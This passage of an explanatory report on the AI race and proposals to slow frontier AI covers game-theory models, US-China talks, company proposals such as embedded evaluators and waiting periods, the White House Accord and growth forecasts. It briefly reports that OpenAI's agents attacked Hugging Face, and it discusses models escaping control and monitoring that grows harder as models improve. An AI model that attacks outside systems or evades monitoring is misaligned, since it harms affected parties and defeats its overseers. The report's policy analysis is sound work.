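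States also need some confidence that their rivals will pause. In the 20 percent example, pausing is better if a state thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. That threshold rises to about 90 percent when the probability of catastrophe is 11 percent, and falls to 11 percent when the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman similarly conclude that the more dangerous the race is, the less reliable verification has to be.

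A greater fear of defeat makes trust harder in the second game. If defeat meant a loss of 40 instead of 20, the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint would rise from 44 to 55 percent in the 20 percent example. But the game would not turn back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is sure of its rival's restraint need not worry about losing.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which trust breaks down. American leaders believe there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, they will build it.

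To prevent this, each country needs to be able to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that countries can do this, because training superintelligence would probably require enormous data centres that satellites can see. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on chips could also help. Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, so inspections need not reveal many military secrets.

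Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspections is harder to share now than it was in 2024, because companies now train frontier models to sell to ordinary businesses, and inspectors would have to decide which commercial training runs went too far. They acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

### Why Tan expects states to deploy anyway

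Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applies his idea of a shared catastrophe to a race between the United States and China. The first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I. If the system is aligned, which has probability π, the leader gets most of a prize V and the follower gets a share S. If it is misaligned, both lose D. More time for safety research raises π. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

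Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe loss, (1 − π)D, is in both lines and cancels out, so leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the area between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe would cost each state 500, and deployment costs 10. The system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, and the follower gets no share of the prize. The leader then expects to lose 30 (80 − 100 − 10), while the follower expects to lose 100. Each state would rather be the leader, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. With the other values unchanged, this holds for any prize worth between 12.5 and 137.5.

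Tan contrasts the AGI race he describes with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first nuclear strike can expect to survive if its rival also refrains, so the destruction a nuclear war would cause discourages attack. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect a country from a rival's mistake.

However, his comparison assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys, which is the right-hand column of the payoff tables. If a state expected its rival to wait as well, it could get zero by waiting instead of losing 30 by deploying. Tan's result therefore explains why states race once they expect each other to, but it does not rule out an agreement to wait.

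Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could help while both sides are far from AGI, because a leader that knew its rival could not deploy for a long time would have time to be careful. But monitoring might make things worse when AGI is close, because a state that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system first. If China is only months behind, this danger could arise quite early.

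A state has even more reason to hurry if it thinks its own AI would be safer. In the example, if the rival's system had only a 70 percent chance of being aligned, the follower would expect to lose 150 instead of 100. Because this incentive grows with the cost of catastrophe, Tan expects that a serious accident would not stop the race and might speed it up.

Based on the payoff tables, an accident that convinced both governments that the probability of catastrophe was 20 percent instead of 5 could give each a reason to pause if the other did. The effect would depend largely on whether each government saw the accident as a warning about its own AI or only about its rival's.

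Tan proposes either making the leader pay for the damage or sharing the prize. It would be difficult to make a country with overwhelming military power pay. In the example, sharing would remove the incentive to rush only if the follower received more than two-fifths of the prize. Even then, the winning country could break its promise to share.

### How to tell whether China is racing

China's government rejects the idea of a race. After American executives called for a slowdown in September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" served nobody's interests. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In the state-run Global Times, the trade scholar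 Cui Fan said Washington appeared to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

China's conduct is better evidence of whether it is racing than its statements are, because a government that was racing could easily say the same things. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of these actors work in the technology industry, which benefits from policies meant to beat China. The claim could still be true even if interested companies exaggerate it. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China could start racing if it came to believe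 that the United States was.

Greater secrecy would be one of the most informative signs that a government was seeking a decisive military advantage from AI. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download. A government seeking such an advantage would probably stop this, and might also restrict what researchers publish and where they travel.

A state's use and purchases of chips are another clue to whether it is sprinting. A sprinting state would gather its best chips into a few huge training centres instead of spreading them across ordinary businesses, and satellite images might show the construction. It would also buy as many foreign chips as it could. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s even though it can buy them under licence, which is some evidence against a sprint. He attributes the low orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, so China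 may be preparing for a longer race.

Attempts to steal frontier models would also suggest a race, though a country that only wanted to keep up would have reason to steal them too. A government's willingness to accept inspections of large training runs would be good evidence against a race, because inspections could expose a secret project.

Commercial competition can look like a national race. American companies are building giant data centres and keeping their methods secret, and Chinese officials could reasonably interpret this as a national effort to reach superintelligence quickly, whatever the US government intends.

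The national-advantage argument does not require China to be racing, because a steady follower would overtake the United States if American developers stopped for longer than their lead. But to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, slower American development would also slow China's.

### What the two governments have agreed

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical descriptions published by the White House and the Chinese State Council, though the American one refers to "super intelligence" throughout. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models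 before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. The next day, Trump said the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

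The military agreement addresses one danger Rendall and colleagues describe, that a race could lead governments to hand nuclear decisions to AI. It does not limit how quickly either country develops AI, and Bessent said that competition would not affect it. By late November, the two governments had announced no training limits or inspection system.

Exchanging test methods could eventually have a larger effect on the race itself. In the payoff tables, restraint is stable only if both governments think catastrophe is likely enough, and tests that both trusted could help them agree on how likely it is. But if the tests convinced both governments that the risk was low, each would have more reason to race.

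## Proposals to slow down together

No government had limited the speed of AI development by the end of November 2026, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for common limits on their own companies and their rivals. They want the benefits of advanced AI, but at a pace that safety work can keep up with.

Proposals to slow down together date back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability, with an international authority to inspect the largest projects.

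### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Two days later, Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to work at Safe Superintelligence.

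The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter write that AI could create a dramatically better future, and that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research. They say the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and ask the American government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

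That modest request appealed even to people who are unsure about slowing down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues doubt whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms, but they still want the government to work out in advance when automated AI research would become dangerous. If AI reached that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They fear that without such preparation, a public backlash could produce badly designed rules, such as broad bans on new data centres.

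### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down as well as prepare, because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

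Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access without waiting for anyone else. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators from an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would get desks, badges and company computers, and could question employees directly. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it made the company look bad.

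The international step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Amodei was least confident about this step, and his next essay focused on American law.

### Five principles for a law

That essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles.

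Amodei would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. They would have to disclose serious incidents publicly, but could limit sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. Thezvi supports this but thinks an unwilling company could easily write a report that met the rules and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic itself keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and a separate one of its own.

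Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test each model for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, internal use or even training. The Decoder reported that in June Amodei compared such tests to the inspections an aircraft must pass before it flies.

Every frontier company would have to have embedded evaluators, much as large banks have supervisors working inside them. The evaluators could be government officials or employees of licensed private organisations. Thezvi says developers have voluntarily let evaluators in but not given them the full access of an employee, because the developers have trade secrets to protect.

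The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build its own successor. Amodei accepts AI assisting with this work but wants to prevent a model from building its successor without human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would probably be exempt. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

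Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait slows research only a little while AI is a useful assistant, but much more once AI does most of the research. Suppose the next model would take researchers 12 months to build without AI. Their existing model doubles their speed, and their new one triples it. If they can use the new model at once, they finish in four months. If they must wait three months to use it, they do half the work at double speed and the rest in another two months, so they finish in five. But if the new model made them 12 times as fast, the wait would lengthen the work from one month to three and a half.

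Under Amodei's last principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each. It could block a model that exceeded a threshold without those measures, even if nobody could identify an imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power and suggests CAISSI, the AI safety body within the government's standards institute, as the agency. He proposes no values for the thresholds, although they would largely determine how much the law slowed developers.

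He wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they meet those standards. He also wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that broke a voluntary promise could endanger the public.

### OpenAI's limit on capability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. Like Amodei, they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. They also want a limit on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limit could rise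 as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

Their case for common standards is based partly on OpenAI's experience. In September, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards.

A capability limit requires a way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

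(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For example, a model that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another has a perplexity of 4, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admits perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Developers divide text into different units and can test on different texts, and a model scores too well on text it saw in training. A model that reasons for longer may also solve much harder problems without predicting text any better, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became far more capable. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but outsiders cannot check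 the internal code that produced them.

Perplexity is an especially awkward measure for a limit defined relative to people. Even language models that are much worse than people at other tasks already predict text better than people do. Someone would have to decide which score counts as too great an advantage over people.

The proposed test for passing the first threshold is more practical. Developers must be able to reliably monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as its models have improved. The statement does not specify who would enforce any of this. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

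### What the White House Accord requires

The companies had already made some shared promises. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text.

Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agree to meet and set safety standards, and say it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

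Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it is not a law and does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could keep every promise in the Accord and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

| | White House Accord | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
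|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Left open | Federal law |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator for each company | Left open | Official or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |
| Power to block a model | None | Left open | Yes, including during training |
| Limit on AI improving its successors | None | None specified | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Limit on capability | None | Rising limits relative to people | Thresholds tied to safety measures |

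### Whom would the rules keep out?

When companies ask for regulation, people may suspect that they want to exclude competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. His objection is a reason for legislators to write the rules, and Amodei also says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

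Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, expects legislation to have the same problem. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that companies with large legal teams would shape the rules, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut models down. Court review would partly address the concern about officials, but would do less to limit companies' influence over the rules.

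The details of a law would determine how many companies it affected. In Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentator repeats the complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic covers models trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 1 percent of what current frontier models use. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. But according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's policy framework covers only developers that also have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up below both limits would be exempt whatever the size of its models.

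The waiting period could even help competitors catch up. It would restrict a company that had just built a significantly more capable model, while companies that were behind could keep using their own models. Compulsory evaluators and security measures are more likely to favour incumbents, because the largest companies can most easily pay for them.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. But a law requiring companies to keep the parameters of their most capable models secret would in practice ban open releases of those models. Supporters of such a law should defend that restriction openly. They can argue that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once others have copied it.

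### Checking a speed limit

Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. An essay in The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

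This is a strong objection to a limit on the rate of progress, because nobody knows how to measure that rate. A waiting period is easier to check from inside a company. Evaluators would need to know when training finished and which models the research teams used afterwards, and they could learn both from computer logs. This is why Amodei puts embedded evaluators first.

The exemption for safety research would still be difficult to enforce. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research under its 14-day rule. Some research advances both safety and capabilities, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it better at research. Evaluators could examine disputed projects, but only if developers gave them access, which developers have so far been reluctant to do.

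Inspections abroad would be even harder. The Hot Air commentator predicts that no Chinese company will let Western auditors into its laboratories. Technology that could verify compliance with an agreement without exposing secrets might help, and Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up its development.

### Agreeing without forming a cartel

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals that limit trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay releasing better models, customers could complain that they had formed a cartel, and a good motive might not protect the companies. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and Infobae reports that he wants the government to grant an exemption so competitors can discuss limits on speed.

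The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared method of testing for bioweapons knowledge restricts competition much less than a shared release schedule. Trump's signature on the Accord does not change competition law, so companies would be safest discussing only standards at the meetings the Accord calls for.

A law that imposed the limits would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying Congress instead of making a deal with its rivals. But laws take time to pass, and Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. Legal uncertainty is therefore most troublesome while, in his view, AI is advancing dangerously fast. It does not prevent a company from slowing down on its own.

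### Rivals outside the rule

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The Hot Air commentary notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one performance index. In September, 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities published a road map towards AI that improves the methods used to build its successors. China's safety framework warns about the trend towards such AI.

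Amodei wants to slow China by other means. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, end Chinese access to data centres abroad, protect companies' secrets, and stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Thezvi agrees that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

How long the lead would last depends on how much the rule slowed American companies. In the waiting-period example, the rule adds one month to the work on each model when AI triples researchers' speed. If the rule did not delay Chinese developers, a lead of six to 12 months would then last for six to 12 models. When AI makes researchers 12 times as fast, the rule adds two and a half months to each model, and the lead disappears after three to five models. The waiting period would therefore use up the lead fastest when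 it did most to restrain self-improvement. By then, the United States would need either effective export controls or an agreement with China.

Asking China for joint restraint may conflict with trying to cut off its chip supply, because Chinese leaders are unlikely to trust a country that does both. The New Indian Express essay also describes a race model which suggests that a follower stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

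### Releases after the call for restraint

The companies kept releasing stronger models after endorsing a slower pace. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its stock-market listing. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so these releases did not break a promise. Releases are also a poor measure of how fast companies are developing AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's prediction that research would probably not slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. If he is right, fewer releases would make development look slower without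 slowing it, and companies would be using increasingly powerful models in private.

A company's requests to legislators are better evidence of its intentions, because a rule that applied to every developer would not put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic's record on such requests is mixed. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, its representatives were circulating a draft bill in October that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

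The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. Six weeks later, Amodei called for a power to block models even without an imminent danger, and for states to be free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or Anthropic may have been asking for what it thought Congress would pass. Its lobbying in 2027 should make this clearer.

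### Critics who want more

Some critics think even the November principles are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Casar wants to outlaw any AI "too powerful for humans to control".

Their disagreement with Amodei is about whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe. He believes it can and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how the company would recognise that it was wrong. If researchers do not know how to align superintelligence, a 90-day wait lets them study each model but does not ensure that they will solve the problem before the next one. Amodei's thresholds could in principle stop development until the problem was solved, but that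 would depend on where the thresholds were set, which he has not proposed, and on an agency willing to enforce them for years.

### Laws so far, and how to tell whether a rule binds

At the start of December 2026, no federal law yet limited the speed of AI development, but Congress had several bills to choose from. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the act stronger than Anthropic's draft bill.

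Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers. Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and could send in government auditors. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Trump seemed unlikely to sign new rules for AI.

Democrats will control both houses from January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects them to have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 250 of the 435 representatives. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks strong rules are unlikely to get that support at today's level of concern. He is more hopeful about narrower measures,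 such as protecting models from theft and strengthening export controls.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But the scope of this duty depends on one disputed definition, and OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

The American government has also restricted models without a new law. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for nearly three weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and restrict parts of it, according to Fortune (2026). These orders show that the government can make a frontier developer accept a costly delay, but they controlled only who could use finished models. They did not limit training or apply one published standard to every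 developer.

A rule binds if it makes companies accept a disadvantage they would otherwise have avoided. Good evidence would be an agency blocking a model its developer wanted to train, or evaluators confirming that a company had kept its best new model out of capability research while a rival was catching up. If every model passed its tests on the date its developer had already planned, the rule would probably not be slowing anyone, but outsiders would need to know the original plans to check. As Tech Trenches observes, they cannot check Anthropic's six-week training delay because the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one.

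Penalties also have to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the two-firm example at the start, a firm that hurries while its rival keeps to the normal pace gains $15 billion. The fine would have to exceed $30 billion if inspectors caught half of all violations, and $150 billion if they caught one in ten. An agency that could stop a company from using the model would not need fines that large, because the company would lose much of the gain it had hoped for.

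## The size and timing of the benefits, and the risk they would justify

A rule that slowed AI development by a year would postpone some of its benefits, but forecasts of those benefits differ by a factor of more than a hundred. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. If AI raised annual growth from 3 percent to 20 percent, output after a year would be $120 trillion instead of $103 trillion. A year's delay would then cost $17 trillion at first, and more as the economy grew. If AI raised growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the same delay would cost about $100 billion.

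### Why growth forecasts differ

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over or assist within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving per task, about 14 percent. This gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year.

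Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of the world economy, is at the other extreme. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and some of the extra output goes to further investment. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year, mainly because companies can add AI workers by buying chips, whereas the human workforce grows slowly.

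Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with default model settings, growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Passing 30 percent a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles: investors unsure how far automation will go, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. With 40 percent of tasks automated, growth still reached 12 percent a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

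Tasks that AI cannot do may hold back everything else. If AI wrote every legal brief in seconds, cases would still have to wait for a judge. Economists call such tasks weak links. To see how much they matter, suppose machines did a fraction β of all tasks in unlimited amounts and for free, and every worker moved to the remaining tasks. Leaving out land, buildings and other capital, a standard formula says that output would be multiplied by

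(1 − β)^(1/ρ − 1).

Here ρ is a negative number. The further it is below zero, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task with plenty of another.

| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by, with GATE's default bottlenecks (ρ = −0.65) | With severe bottlenecks (ρ = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 345 | 32 |

Acemoglu and GATE differ mostly because they assume AI will take over different shares of tasks. If AI takes over only 5 percent of tasks, output cannot rise by more than 14 percent, however good the machines are. Bottlenecks matter more in disagreements among people who expect AI to do at least half of all tasks.

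In this second dispute, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of tasks done by machines had stayed as it was in 1950, American private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines improve faster than people do, so most growth has come from giving machines more of the work. If AI continues this pattern, growth would reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, growth would explode, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last tasks holding back output. These figures are preliminary, and the historical measurements rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines took over and when.

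*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links. But when AI will take over those links matters just as much. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation.

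### Gains so far

Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks already looks too low for programming, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. But that is one kind of work at the company that makes Claude, so it is weak evidence about nursing or construction. GATE's share is too high, because the model assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that AI has progressed more slowly in physical work, and lists regulation among the bottlenecks the model leaves out, since the law may reserve some jobs for people. But the model also leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which could make growth faster.

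Bottlenecks have limited the gains from AI even in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. When AI speeds up coding, people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade somebody to use it.

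Among companies, too, the use of AI has grown faster than its reported effect on profit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This is weak evidence about the long run, though. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so their early results would have been a poor guide to electricity's long-run value.

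GATE's short-term predictions have been poor. With its default settings, it predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and puts the ideal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Anthropic's computing commitments for many years ahead come to less than 4 percent of that. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The model is less useful for predicting when growth will accelerate than for showing that this could happen well before AI can do everything.

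### Who would receive the gains

Faster growth may not benefit most people. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year, but wages fall by about 85 percent. As long as some tasks still need people, workers become scarce and their pay can rise. Once machines can do everything, employers have no reason to pay a worker more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

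In that world, almost all the gains go to the owners of chips, companies and land unless governments share them. A worker with no savings would lose from the arrival of AGI and so gain from a delay. GATE cannot capture this because it models a single average household. So far, AI's effects on employment have been much smaller. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 finding no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

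Customers have done better because AI prices have fallen steeply, so developers keep only part of the value they create and users receive some of the rest. But cheap AI would not fully compensate people who lost their wages, since they would still have to pay for housing and land.

### From a discovery to a patient

The larger part of the case for speed is lives saved by medicine, though these are harder to include in an economic forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

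After researchers discover a treatment, doctors still have to test it, companies have to manufacture it and health systems have to deliver it. The first Covid-19 vaccines went from design to authorisation in under a year, but a year after that, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

Amodei argued that trials are slow partly because most new drugs have only small effects. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many. But even with a better drug, it would take 30 years to observe whether a treatment given at 60 keeps people healthy at 90. To find out sooner, researchers would need an early sign, such as a blood test result, that reliably predicts later health, and confirming that it does could also take years.

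To see how these steps affect the cost of delay, suppose AGI finds a treatment one year after it arrives, trials take four years, and manufacturing and delivery take three.

| Other limits on the treatment | Reaches patients if AGI arrives in year 0 | If AGI arrives in year 1 | Delay for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 8 | Year 9 | 1 year |
| Researchers with existing AI would find it halfway through year 2 anyway | Year 8 | Year 8.5 | 6 months |
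| Trials cannot start until a test for ageing is ready in year 3 | Year 10 | Year 10 | None |

If slow trials are the only limit on how soon patients benefit from AGI, delaying AGI by a year still delays its treatments by a year. If those treatments would have prevented a tenth of the 170,000 deaths a day, the delay leads to 6.2 million more deaths. But if treatments take eight years to reach patients, those deaths would occur in the ninth year, and someone with two years to live would gain nothing from getting AGI a year sooner. The eight-year lag would hardly change Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent, because most of the gain in his model is centuries away, but it undermines the argument for hurrying to save people who are already terminally ill.

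Delay does less harm when something else would have held up the treatment anyway, or when researchers could have found it without AGI. Laboratories could keep using existing models under a limit on new frontier models. Governments could also use the time to expand hospitals' capacity for trials, which a sudden increase in promising drugs would otherwise overwhelm. Nobody knows which row of the table describes most diseases. A new antibiotic probably belongs nearer the top, and a treatment for ageing nearer the bottom.

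### How much risk higher consumption would justify

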